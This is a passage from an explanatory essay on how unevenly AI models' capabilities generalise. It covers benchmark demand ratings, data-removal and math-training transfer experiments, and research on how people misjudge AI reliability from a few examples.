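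The ADeLe Team, the researchers behind the method, turned this into a percentage for the 14 benchmarks that met the standard on at least one scale. They took the scales each benchmark is claimed to measure and the scales it actually measures, and divided the number that appear in both groups by the number that appear in at least one. OmniMath, a set of olympiad problems, is claimed to measure four scales. It measures two of those and two others, so it gets 2/6, or 33%. The highest result was 40%, for the science benchmark SciBench, and nine of the 14 got zero.

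A zero can be misleading, though. If every question in a benchmark demanded level 4 logic, the standard deviation would be zero and the benchmark would fail the first condition, even though no model could pass it without strong logic. It would be poor at placing models along the whole scale, but it could still identify the ones that are good enough at logic. The percentages also depend on the chosen thresholds of 2 and 1.

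The ratings are more convincing when they explain why benchmarks with similar labels give different results. A small DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, although both supposedly test mathematical reasoning. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2. A typical GSM8K question demands 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, while the hard OlymMATH problems demand around 4, and sometimes 5. People who tested the model on only one of these benchmarks could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about whether it can reason, depending on which they used. It also scored 59.1% on GPQA, slightly below its 61.8% on the easy version of OlymMATH. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easy OlymMATH problems, but also requires knowledge of natural and applied sciences.

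### The case against factor analysis

The ADeLe Team argues that factor analysis works for people because the structure of human abilities changes little from one decade to the next, and because psychologists have spent decades building tests that cover most of those abilities. Neither condition holds for AI, since developers replace their models every few months and researchers mostly use whatever benchmarks are available.

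An unstable population is a problem because a capability that every model has, or that none has, produces no variance in the scores and so no factor. Take three invented models that read equally well but differ in logic:

| Model | Reading | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| X | 95 | 30 |
| Y | 95 | 60 |
| Z | 95 | 90 |

The reading scores don't vary, so their correlation with logic is undefined and no factor can include them. Yet the models couldn't solve written logic problems without reading them. The correlation would also be undefined if all three models scored 5 on reading. Adding an older model that scores 15 on reading and 10 on logic makes the correlation between reading and logic 0.71 across the four models. Reading then appears to be part of a general ability, although X, Y and Z haven't changed.

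ADeLe avoids this because it would measure X's reading ability from X's own results on questions with different reading demands, so adding the older model would make no difference. The ADeLe Team objects to Epoch's index for a similar reason, since a model's score on that index can change when other models or benchmarks are added.

The team has weaker evidence that changing populations have already misled researchers. It cites the early factor studies, where one analysis found three factors and another found only one, but differences in tests and in rotation account for much of that disagreement. The team also considers it inconsistent to say that models have only one to three underlying capabilities and that they are jagged, but both can be true, because a weakness that every model shares makes each of them jagged without adding a factor.

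The dependence on a population is also not always a flaw. Finding out whether models that are better at coding tend to be better at law requires data from a population of models. ADeLe instead assesses what a single model can do.

ADeLe also needs diverse tests, because a model's ability scores depend partly on the questions, though not on other models. Only about 340 questions count towards the curve for modelling other minds, and 13 of those are at level 5. The rule for choosing questions also allows ties, so a question can count towards the natural sciences curve at level 4 while demanding level 4 logic. If most hard science questions also need hard logic, a model with weak logic will get too low a score for science. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the abilities depend to some extent on such correlations.

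### Old models and an AI rater

All 15 models came out before the March 2025 preprint. The strongest, a December 2024 version of o1, got 84% of the questions right even at its lowest reasoning setting, which Zhou and colleagues used. Models from late 2026 would presumably miss far fewer questions, which would leave little to predict unless the test included harder ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore plan to extend the scales beyond level 5.

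A May 2026 copy of the project's website still has version 1.0 and profiles of the original 15 models. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have come out since the preprint, and invites other researchers to help build new versions. Microsoft's summary mentions reasoning gains for GPT-5, which isn't one of the 15, but gives no figures. Other researchers have started to reuse the ratings. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses them to predict the risk of failure before a model answers.

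The failures of recent models may be harder to predict from what a task demands. In Humanity's First Exam, when one of the top models failed in a family of four similar questions, it usually failed only one. A rater would probably rate all four similarly, so the predictor would give them similar chances of success. Zhou and colleagues recognise this limit for questions that differ only in wording. Version 1.0 also covers only text, while most errors in that exam were perceptual.

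To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 questions on each scale, with three people per question, and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's average agreement with the resulting ratings was 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 usually counts as good. However, a score of 0.86 is compatible with frequent disagreements of one level. The index compares the variance between raters with the variance of random ratings, which is 35/12 for six equally likely levels. Two raters who always differ by one level have a variance of 0.5, so they score 1 − 0.5/(35/12), or about 0.83. The human raters had also helped to develop the method, and outsiders might interpret the rubrics differently.

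GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models. A likely reason is that Zhou and colleagues removed questions when the graders disagreed about GPT-4o's answers, which made its results cleaner than the other models'. Its ratings may also reflect what it finds hard itself, but that probably isn't the main reason, because it was also the most predictable model for both baselines, which don't use the ratings. Ratings from DeepSeek-V3 predicted about as well as GPT-4o's, so the method doesn't depend on one company's model. Ratings from a much smaller Llama model were moderately worse.

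### Whether the 18 capabilities are separate

Accurate predictions don't show that a model has 18 separate capabilities. Suppose a model had only one ability, and each question's difficulty equaled its highest demand rating. A random forest given all 18 ratings would learn this pattern and still predict well.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the forest predicts almost as well with only six of its 19 inputs, with AUROC falling by 0.01 to 0.03 on average. The six were logical reasoning, abstraction, knowledge of formal sciences, identifying relevant information, knowing the limits of one's knowledge, and unguessability. For o1, the smaller set did better on new benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.737 against 0.710 for the full set, perhaps because the forest fit patterns in the extra ratings that did not carry over. A forest that used only atypicality, volume and unguessability also predicted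 fairly well, so some of the accuracy comes from features of the questions that have little to do with cognitive skill.

Zhou and colleagues give two capabilities separate scales if many conceivable tasks need a lot of one and little of the other, whether or not the two go together in people or in AI. Across the benchmark questions, demands correlated above 0.8 for only two pairs of scales, both involving abstraction. These correlations describe which demands occur together in the questions. A model's abilities could still rise together on all 18 scales, just as a person's height and arm length are different measurements but usually increase together.

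The ability profiles are better evidence, because the models rank in different orders on different scales, which wouldn't happen if there were only a single ability. Knowledge depends mostly on a model's size, while models trained to reason at length do better at logic, quantitative reasoning and identifying relevant information, even when small. DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model got 70% of all the questions right and Llama 3.1 405B got 68%, although Llama is about 29 times as large. The smaller model's reasoning seems to make up for its weaker knowledge. This supports at least two partly separate groups of abilities, which is far fewer than 18.

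Some uses of the profiles also assume that one ability can change while the others stay the same. Zhou and colleagues argue that if the DeepSeek model's quantitative ability dropped from 4.5 to 3, its GSM8K score would hardly change, whereas a drop to 1 would lower the score greatly. This argument holds the model's logic and reading constant. The predictions can't test the assumption, because they come from models whose abilities nobody has altered. A direct test would be to retrain a model on one ability and measure the others again.

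## What happens to other skills when one is trained or left out

Scores on different skills may correlate because the skills share a basis or because developers work on improving all of them. Correlations alone can't distinguish these explanations, but a training experiment can help. Researchers train two versions of a model on different data, keep everything else equal, and see which scores differ.

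Suppose a developer removes every logic puzzle from the training data. If solving puzzles depends on the same abilities as mathematics and other skills, the model should still solve most puzzles, because it will have learned most of what it needs from the rest of its training. If puzzle-solving is a separate skill, the puzzle score should fall sharply. The mathematics score should change little in either case, so the most informative result of a removal experiment is how far the targeted skill falls.

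### A hacking score with and without hacking data

The Chinese company Moonshot ran a removal experiment of this kind on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large model it released in October 2026. Moonshot made the model by giving an earlier one, Kimi K3, much more training. Part of that was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily as this training grew. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training text and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both before release and kept the ordinary programming tasks. According to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (AsiaOne, 2026), the company wanted to avoid extending the frontier of hacking ability with a model that anyone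 can download.

Moonshot's in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. It passes if it succeeds within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores in the middle column below. The last column shows the success rate per attempt, calculated by assuming that all tasks are equally hard, that attempts are independent and that Kimi K3 also had three attempts.

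| Model | Solved | Implied success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 13% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with security data | 90.5% | 54% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 43% |

The score rose by 57.2 points over Kimi K3 with the security data and by 47.7 points without it, so about 83% of the improvement remained. That percentage somewhat overstates how much remained, because scores near the top of a test have little room to differ. Measured per attempt, a little over 70% remained. Removing the data also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

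This looks like strong transfer, but only between closely related skills. Finding a flaw to exploit it is much like finding one to fix it, and the training still included the programming data. Moonshot also built on Kimi K3 instead of starting again, so whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking probably remained. The 47.7-point rise over Kimi K3 reflects everything that changed between the two models, including far more computation, so the 9.5-point difference between the two versions of K3.1 Pro is better evidence about the data.

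That rise is still oddly large compared with the gain in general programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the score on the company's test of long coding projects rose only from 55.95% to 61.2%. Hacking may still follow general programming skill, because an exploit needs many steps to succeed in a row, so a small improvement at each step can greatly raise the overall success rate. A model that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time completes 35% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 82%. Kimi K3 may also have been unusually weak at hacking for its general level, since The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a large gap on exploits. Some of the rise would then be hacking catching up with the model's other skills.

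### Facts a model never read

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens, and left out text about hazardous biology for some of them. They listed key terms and discarded every document that contained at least two of them, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. They then gave the filtered models extra passes over the remaining text, so that every model trained on the same amount.

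They measured hazardous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on it, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they also hid the options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer by itself. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Yet the filtering caused no apparent loss on 53 subjects outside biology, or on tests of common sense and reading.

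The other scores held up, but this is weak evidence for separate skills because the models were still trained on more than 90% of the documents. The collapse of the targeted score is stronger evidence, because the models did not infer the missing facts from the rest of the training text, which included a lot of ordinary science.

The facts were also hard to put back. O'Brien and colleagues trained the finished models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, in up to 10,000 steps, and the filtered models still performed well below the unfiltered one. They also tested circuit breaking, a method that scrambles how a finished model processes a topic. Models treated that way quickly recovered their hazardous knowledge after further training on unrelated Wikipedia articles, because the knowledge had never been removed. Training on the same articles did not restore the knowledge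 in the filtered models.

The filtered models had lost such facts but could still read a technical passage and find answers in it. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract.

This suggests an explanation for why knowledge may be separable and reasoning may not. Few documents state which mutations appeared in a particular virus experiment, and hardly anything else implies it. Steps such as ruling out an alternative or noticing a contradiction appear in court judgments, repair manuals and detective stories, so no filter could remove them without removing most of the text. O'Brien and colleagues propose a similar distinction between precise knowledge and general tendencies, noting that filtering out toxic text does not reliably stop a model from producing it. They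 did not try to remove reasoning, so applying their distinction to it is a guess.

The knowledge explanation fits the contrast with Moonshot's model, whose hacking score fell by only 9.5 points. But the two experiments differ in too many ways to show whether it is right. Moonshot's model is about 400 times as large, and Moonshot removed data only from later training. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also weak even for their size, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered one reached 50% on the biology test. A stronger model might infer more of what it had not read.

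*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) removed some or all of the training data for one skill at a time in five domains, including chess and SMILES (a notation for writing molecules as text), using models of up to 7 billion parameters. Models trained without any data for a skill still learned part of it from the rest of their training data. When the data was restored, they needed only a small fraction of what an untrained model would have needed, and models that had made more general progress needed less.

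But improving the models did not close the gap by itself. The paper's equations imply that a model without the data falls further behind an ordinary model as both improve, because the rest of the text helps less and less. Research on data filtering is consistent with this. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes an attempt to remove medical ability while keeping biology, by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. According to the summary in *DETER* (2026), this method works better on larger models.

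General ability therefore seems to help a model learn a missing skill more than it makes up for not having it. That is a kind of generality, but a test given before the relearning would not detect it. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data*, a model's score on a withheld skill was a poor guide to how much data it would need to learn that skill. It is less clear why relearning took little training there and a lot in *Deep Ignorance*. One possible reason is that a model can grasp the rules of chess from a few examples but has to learn facts about viruses one by one. The amount of training needed also depended on how the researchers had removed the skill.

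### Training on mathematics alone

The opposite experiment adds training in one subject and tests the others. The subject is usually mathematics, because a program can check the answers. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 downloadable models that developers had tuned for reasoning. All were good at mathematics, but many had improved little in other subjects or had become worse at them. The training method was the best predictor of whether gains carried over, ahead of the model's size. Models trained by reinforcement learning kept or improved their other skills, while models trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some.

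Those models differed in many other ways too, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They took Qwen3-14B-Base, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 14 billion parameters and no training as a chatbot, and about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned to reproduce the solutions of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and the researchers kept only solutions that reached the right answer. Another copy wrote its own solutions and got a reward when the final answer was correct. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

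| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Healthcare exams (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
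| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Spotting invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both methods raised scores on the competition mathematics problems by about 40 points. After imitation, however, the model got worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. After reinforcement, it improved on every test in the table, although it was trained only on mathematics.

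Huan and colleagues trace the difference to how much each method changed the model's writing. They compared each trained model's word choices with those the original model would have preferred. In a resignation email, the model trained by reinforcement departed from the original's preferences at 14 tokens, and the one trained by imitation at 158. Many of the 158 were words like "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which suit a long mathematical solution but not a resignation email. Reinforcement adjusts what a model already writes, whereas imitation pulls all of its writing towards another model's style. So part of the contrast reflects damage to old skills rather than how far mathematics helps with other skills.

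Some of the gains are also too large to be new skill. ACPBench consists of yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so a model that guessed should score far above 10.7%. The original model probably failed mainly because its answers were not in a form the marking program could read. Training on mathematics probably taught it to finish with a clear answer. CoQA's questions are about a passage given to the model, and a 14-billion-parameter model can surely answer more than a tenth of them.

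The paper's summary measure, the Transferability Index, divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics, so 100% would mean that other skills gained proportionally as much as mathematics. For the reinforced model, the index is about 80% on the four other reasoning tests. But its score on the planning test rose from 10.7 to 65.4, a relative gain of 511%, which makes up 87% of the four gains added together. Without that test, the index drops to about 15%. The gains of 15 points in science and 11 in programming are better evidence of transfer, and they are considerable for a model that practised neither.

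### Which subjects help which

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a specialist model in each of four domains, including mathematics, general reasoning and SQL (a language for querying databases), and tested each specialist on the other three. It reports guaranteed minimum accuracy instead of ordinary scores. The specialists improved on the original model in nine of the twelve pairings.

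Transfer depended heavily on which domain was trained and which was tested. Training in mathematics improved results in every other domain, raising general reasoning by as much as 25.9 points, but training in SQL lowered mathematics results by about 4 points. General reasoning improved with every kind of training, while no model trained in another domain had a guaranteed accuracy above 13% on SQL.

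Overlapping processes explain this pattern better than a single common ability does. If every skill drew on the same ability, training that raised it should help everywhere, though more on some tests than others. Mathematics may exercise steps that many tasks need, while SQL also requires a particular notation that can be learned only by practising it. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) also found markedly different patterns of transfer from each of six domains. When a program chose what to practise next based on how much each domain seemed to help the others, the trained model beat one with a random schedule in all six.

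The difference between reinforcement and imitation also appears within mathematics. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a smaller relative of Huan and colleagues' model, to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements. The model first imitated examples and then practised with rewards. Its scores on four standard mathematics tests that it had not trained for rose during the second stage. In real analysis, its success rate rose from 23% to 46%, although only 6.7% of the practice problems came from that field. These results show transfer only from one kind of mathematics to another.

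*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) separated the tasks a model practises from the way its answers are graded. The grader was either a program that checks the answer or a reward model, a second AI model that scores how good an answer seems. Practising on ordinary chat requests graded by a reward model improved mathematics and coding almost as much as practising mathematics with checked answers did, which makes it less clear what the models are learning.

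Chat requests can't have taught the model much mathematics. More likely, it had learned the mathematics from its original training text, and almost any sensible practice taught it to use what it knew. The same may be true of many of the gains in Huan and colleagues' experiment. If so, these studies show that one habit, such as working carefully towards a clear answer, helps on many tests, but they provide less evidence about whether learning something new in one subject helps in another.

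Transfer in the other direction was poor. Models got better at open-ended requests only when a reward model did the grading, and they gained more when the practice was more open-ended. When a checking program did the grading, the improvement soon levelled off whatever the tasks were. This is relevant to the weaknesses in taste and judgement that Mollick found in Claude Fable 5.2, since developers can automatically check a proof but not whether a literature course is enjoyable. The experiment used short, single answers from models that did not reason at length first, so longer practice on harder tasks might give a different result.

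### A puzzle solver that fails the easiest puzzles

All of these experiments treat a subject such as mathematics as one skill. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) shows that training may not cover even one small task evenly. The task is the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid with one empty square until they are in order.

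Bhatia generated a million random starting boards and solved each one with a conventional program. He wrote every solution as a sentence, with 16 symbols for the starting board, one symbol for each move and a full stop when the puzzle was done. He then trained a small language model from scratch to predict the next symbol. On 3,000 new random boards, the model failed only twice, and on 2,996 it made exactly the same moves as the conventional program. There are more than ten trillion possible boards, so it could not have memorised the answers.

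Yet the model failed when Bhatia gave it a board one move from completion. It made a few needless moves and then tried to slide a blocked tile. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability above 97%, so a user could not have spotted the errors by looking for low confidence.

The cause is that random boards are almost never easy. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training boards would probably include none. Every training solution passes through a board one move from the end, so the model had practised that last move a million times, but always after a long series of other moves. It had not learned to make the same move when it was given that board at the start, though a person would easily see that the situation is the same.

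A model that has learned only one puzzle is an extreme case. Large language models train on far more varied material, including many easy examples, and the demonstration can't show how often they have gaps like this. It does show how a test can miss such a gap. Anyone who tested this model on random boards would report 99.9% and have no reason to suspect that it couldn't finish a solved puzzle. The demonstration also shows that difficulty for people is a poor guide to where the gaps are, because they depended on how rare a board was in training.

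### Why developers train on hundreds of domains

Moonshot AI reports training Kimi K3.1 Pro on hundreds of domains at once, with gains in every one. If training transferred freely between skills, a developer could train a model only on mathematics and programming and expect its other skills to improve too. Burnham treats spending on such broad training as evidence for the "contingent" explanation, in which every skill needs its own training.

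Spending on specialised tasks is evidence that transfer is incomplete, but not that it is small. A company will pay for such tasks whenever the extra improvement is worth more than they cost, however much the model has gained from other training. In Moonshot's removal experiment, the score on its hacking test rose by 47.7 points without the security data and by a further 9.5 points with them. Most of the gain did not depend on the security data, but adding them halved the number of failures, an improvement that a customer who relied on that skill would gladly pay for.

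Training on varied tasks may also make a model's general skills more dependable. Bhatia's model would probably have learned to finish easy boards if a small share of its training had started with them, and practice on hundreds of kinds of task may fill similar gaps in a large model. If so, this would be part of why developers buy tasks in many fields. Moonshot trained on all its domains together, so its results can't separate this benefit from the direct effect of practising each domain. To separate them, a developer would have to leave out whole domains that aren't closely related to anything else in the training data, such as financial research or three-dimensional design, and publish how far each score fell.

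## How people judge an AI system from a few examples

Many users try an AI system on a handful of tasks and decide from the results what else to give it. People judge new colleagues in the same way, and they are usually right, because few people can do a hard task in their field without being able to do the easier ones. An accountant who can consolidate the books of an international group, for example, can almost certainly add up a page of receipts.

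How much a hard success reveals depends on how many test-takers can do the hard task but not the easy one. In each of these two invented groups of 100, 80 can do the easy task and 50 can do the hard one:

| Can do | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Both tasks | 50 | 40 |
| Only the easy task | 30 | 40 |
| Only the hard task | 0 | 10 |
| Neither task | 20 | 10 |

A person picked at random has an 80% chance of managing the easy task, and a person who succeeds at the hard task is certain to manage it. An AI system that succeeds at the hard task still has an 80% chance of managing the easy one (40 of the 50), so its success on the hard task is no evidence about the easy task.

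AI systems' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Even so, a model's success on a hard task is little evidence that it can do an easy task that every model is bad at.

### Human difficulty as a guide to machines

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested how people judge ChatGPT, using mathematics problems on which its success was unrelated to how hard people find them. Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that are harder for people. As Raux explains in Colloquy's *Pitfalls of Anthropomorphism*, participants predicted other people's results fairly accurately, but they overestimated the AI on easier problems and underestimated it on harder ones. Seeing many of its actual results did not correct this mistake, which could lead people to use the AI too much or too little. In an interview with Zaino, in *New Research Highlights the Psychology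 and Policy of AI and Algorithms*, Raux described the pattern as an overreaction to both successes on hard problems and mistakes on easy ones.

People misjudge an AI model's choices as well as its abilities. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted other people's choices much more accurately than an AI model's.

People also seem to expect an AI's abilities to go together. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) gave 203 people 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI. Those who never saw their partner's real scores expected a human partner to beat them by 0.8 points out of 12, and an AI partner by 3.0. Those who saw the real scores after every set still expected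 an AI's scores in the four subjects to rise and fall together much more than a person's would.

The researchers call this a "general intelligence" bias. It was a mistake in this experiment partly because of how they built the AI partners. For each subject, they picked language models whose accuracy matched that of the human partners, so each AI partner was several models combined to have a person's strengths and weaknesses. Scores in different subjects often correlate more strongly among individual models than among people, so it is reasonable to start by expecting an AI's abilities to go together. The participants' slow learning is more worrying. After all 16 sets, those with a weak AI partner still placed its score in each subject too close to its overall average, so they underrated its best subjects and overrated its worst.

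### The human generalization function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied such inferences on a much larger scale in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They define the human generalization function, *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*), as the chance a person gives AI model *f* of answering question *x* correctly after seeing how it answered question *x*′.

One online survey measured how people revise their expectations of a language model after seeing an answer to a single question. It used 16,347 questions from 79 tasks, of which 57 were MMLU subjects and 22 came from BIG-Bench Hard. Each participant first estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise the estimate. Each person did this for 15 pairs of questions.

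For most random pairs, people didn't change their estimates. To find more pairs that led people to revise them, Vafa and colleagues ran the survey in seven stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would lead to a revision, and drew most of the next stage's pairs from the top tenth of its predictions. This produced 18,480 judgements. A final stage added 492 pairs for testing, each judged by at least eight people, bringing the total to 18,972. Because of this selection, the data overstate how often people revise their beliefs.

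The revisions were fairly predictable. BERT's predictions for the test pairs had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for predictions based only on whether the first answer was right. Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. Across random pairs, BERT predicted an average 46% chance of revision after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, people reacted in ways that would be sensible with a human colleague. A correct answer to a basic question about colour had little effect on their expectations for a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to change them.

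A smaller test used school chemistry questions and logic puzzles. Participants knew that some answers came from people and some from AI systems, but not which, so they couldn't have applied different standards to the two groups. Participants' confidence matched the people's later results better than the AI systems'. The difference must have come from the answers themselves, with people's successes more closely following the pattern participants expected. This is slight evidence, though, because only 15 people supplied the human answers.

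### How a better model can cause more mistakes

Suppose a firm has 300 tasks a month. Model A gets every task right that model B does, plus some others. A manager tries both on a few hard tasks. A succeeds, so the manager assumes it can do everything and gives it all 300 tasks. B fails, so the manager gives it only the easy ones.

| Tasks | A can do | B can do | A's mistakes in use | B's mistakes in use |
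|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 100 | 98 | 0 | 2 |
| 100 medium | 60 | 50 | 40 | Not given |
| 100 hard | 95 | 10 | 5 | Not given |
| Total | 255 | 158 | 45 | 2 |

Model A, the more capable of the two, gets 45 of its 300 tasks wrong (15%), while model B gets 2 of its 100 wrong (2%). A may still be the better choice, because it completes 255 tasks correctly and B completes 98. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *c* points, A scores 255 − 45*c* and B scores 98 − 2*c*. B scores higher once *c* is above about 3.7, which is not an extreme value for medical or legal work. A's higher error rate is due entirely to the manager's choice of tasks, because A would make no mistakes if it did only the tasks given to B.

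Vafa and colleagues prove that a user can get worse results from the better of two models. This is possible whenever the better model is at least as good on every question but gets something wrong, and the weaker model gets something right. The proof uses a hypothetical user who asks the better model only a question it fails and the weaker model only a question it can answer. No one chooses questions quite that badly, so the practical importance of the result depends on how people actually choose.

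To estimate this, they compared the real answers of eight models with BERT's estimates of what people would believe, using 500 random pairs of questions. A belief *b* scores *b* if the model's answer is right and α(1 − *b*) if it is wrong, and they divide the total by the highest possible total. Here α is the cost of a wrong answer relative to the value of a right one. Someone facing that cost should hand over a question only if the chance of success is at least α/(1 + α). If the costs are equal, that threshold is 50%, and if a wrong answer is 99 times as important, it is 99%. These are the scores of four of the models:

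| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion parameters | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scores highest of the eight models at 50% and lowest at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can perform worse in practice because people trust them too much.

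However, the differences at 99% are tiny. At that threshold, the score is close to 1 minus people's average confidence on questions the model gets wrong. That average is a little over 60% for all four models, and only a point or two higher for GPT-4 than for Alpaca. The published scores have no margins of error. Under a second scoring rule, GPT-4 was still the best at 95%. Also, someone whose confidence is usually around 60% would hand over very few questions if they required 99% confidence.

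GPT-4's lead at 50% may not mean that people understood it better. If people gave every question a 60% chance, a model that was always right would score 0.60 and one that was always wrong would score 0.40. All eight models scored between these values, so people may have had little idea which questions a model would get right after seeing one of its answers, often to an unrelated question. The experiment supports that explanation better than it supports the claim that stronger models mislead people more.

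### The consultants and the jagged frontier

A field experiment at Boston Consulting Group measured the harm misplaced reliance can do. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, which the researchers first released in September 2023. The 758 consultants were in two separate arms. In both, each consultant first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to do a similar task without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it well.

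In the first arm, 385 consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market through 18 tasks, such as proposing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do this kind of work from simple instructions.

The other 373 consultants had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They had notes from interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of figures that looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion if a consultant simply pasted in the material.

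| Result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe: tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brands: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brands: time taken | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Brands: coherence, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the shoe tasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster, and gave answers of about 32% higher quality. On the brand case, they were correct 19 percentage points less often. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between the two kinds of work a "jagged technological frontier" because tasks that seem equally hard to people can fall on opposite sides of it.

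Graders who did not know the correct recommendation gave higher coherence scores to the reports written with GPT-4, even among those that were wrong. A manager reading these reports could not have spotted the mistakes from the quality of the argument. Guidance on using GPT-4 didn't help on the brand case. The group that received guidance did worse than the group with GPT-4 alone, although that difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08).

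Because the second arm used a single case designed for GPT-4 to fail, the experiment can't show how often consultants face such tasks. It also doesn't directly test whether people generalise from examples, since the consultants who did the brand case had not used GPT-4 on the shoe tasks. They may have accepted a plausible answer because it saved time.

The experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues is long out of date as a guide to current AI capabilities. The consultants used the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023, and the researchers point out that a new model can move any given task inside the frontier of what AI can do. But performance is still uneven. When leading models failed on Humanity's First Exam, they usually missed just one of four similar questions, so three successes are weaker evidence about the fourth than most people would expect.

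### Why an average misleads

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) treats uneven AI performance as a problem of missing information. Users can find out how good an AI is on average, but not how reliable it is on their particular task.

Gans compares the AI to a bridge. The pylons are tasks it can do perfectly, and on tasks between two pylons it has to estimate the answer from those on either side. Suppose that spans of 2 metres and 8 metres alternate. The average span is 5 metres, but the 8-metre spans make up 80% of the bridge's length, so the average span beneath people as they cross is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

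In the mathematical version, the right answers vary randomly from each task to the next, like a particle in Brownian motion. At a point *u* metres from one pylon and *v* metres from the next, the expected squared error is then *uv*/(*u* + *v*). It is 2 in the middle of an 8-metre span and 0.5 in the middle of a 2-metre one. Its average over a span is a sixth of the span's length. Using the AI is worth 1 − error/*q*, where *q* is the largest error at which it is still worth using, and doing without it is worth 0. If *q* is 1, the bridge gives these results:

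| How the average is taken | Value per task |
|---|---|
| A benchmark that gives every span equal weight | 0.17 |
| A user who relies on the AI for everything | −0.13 |
| A user who relies on it only where the error is below *q* | 0.24 |

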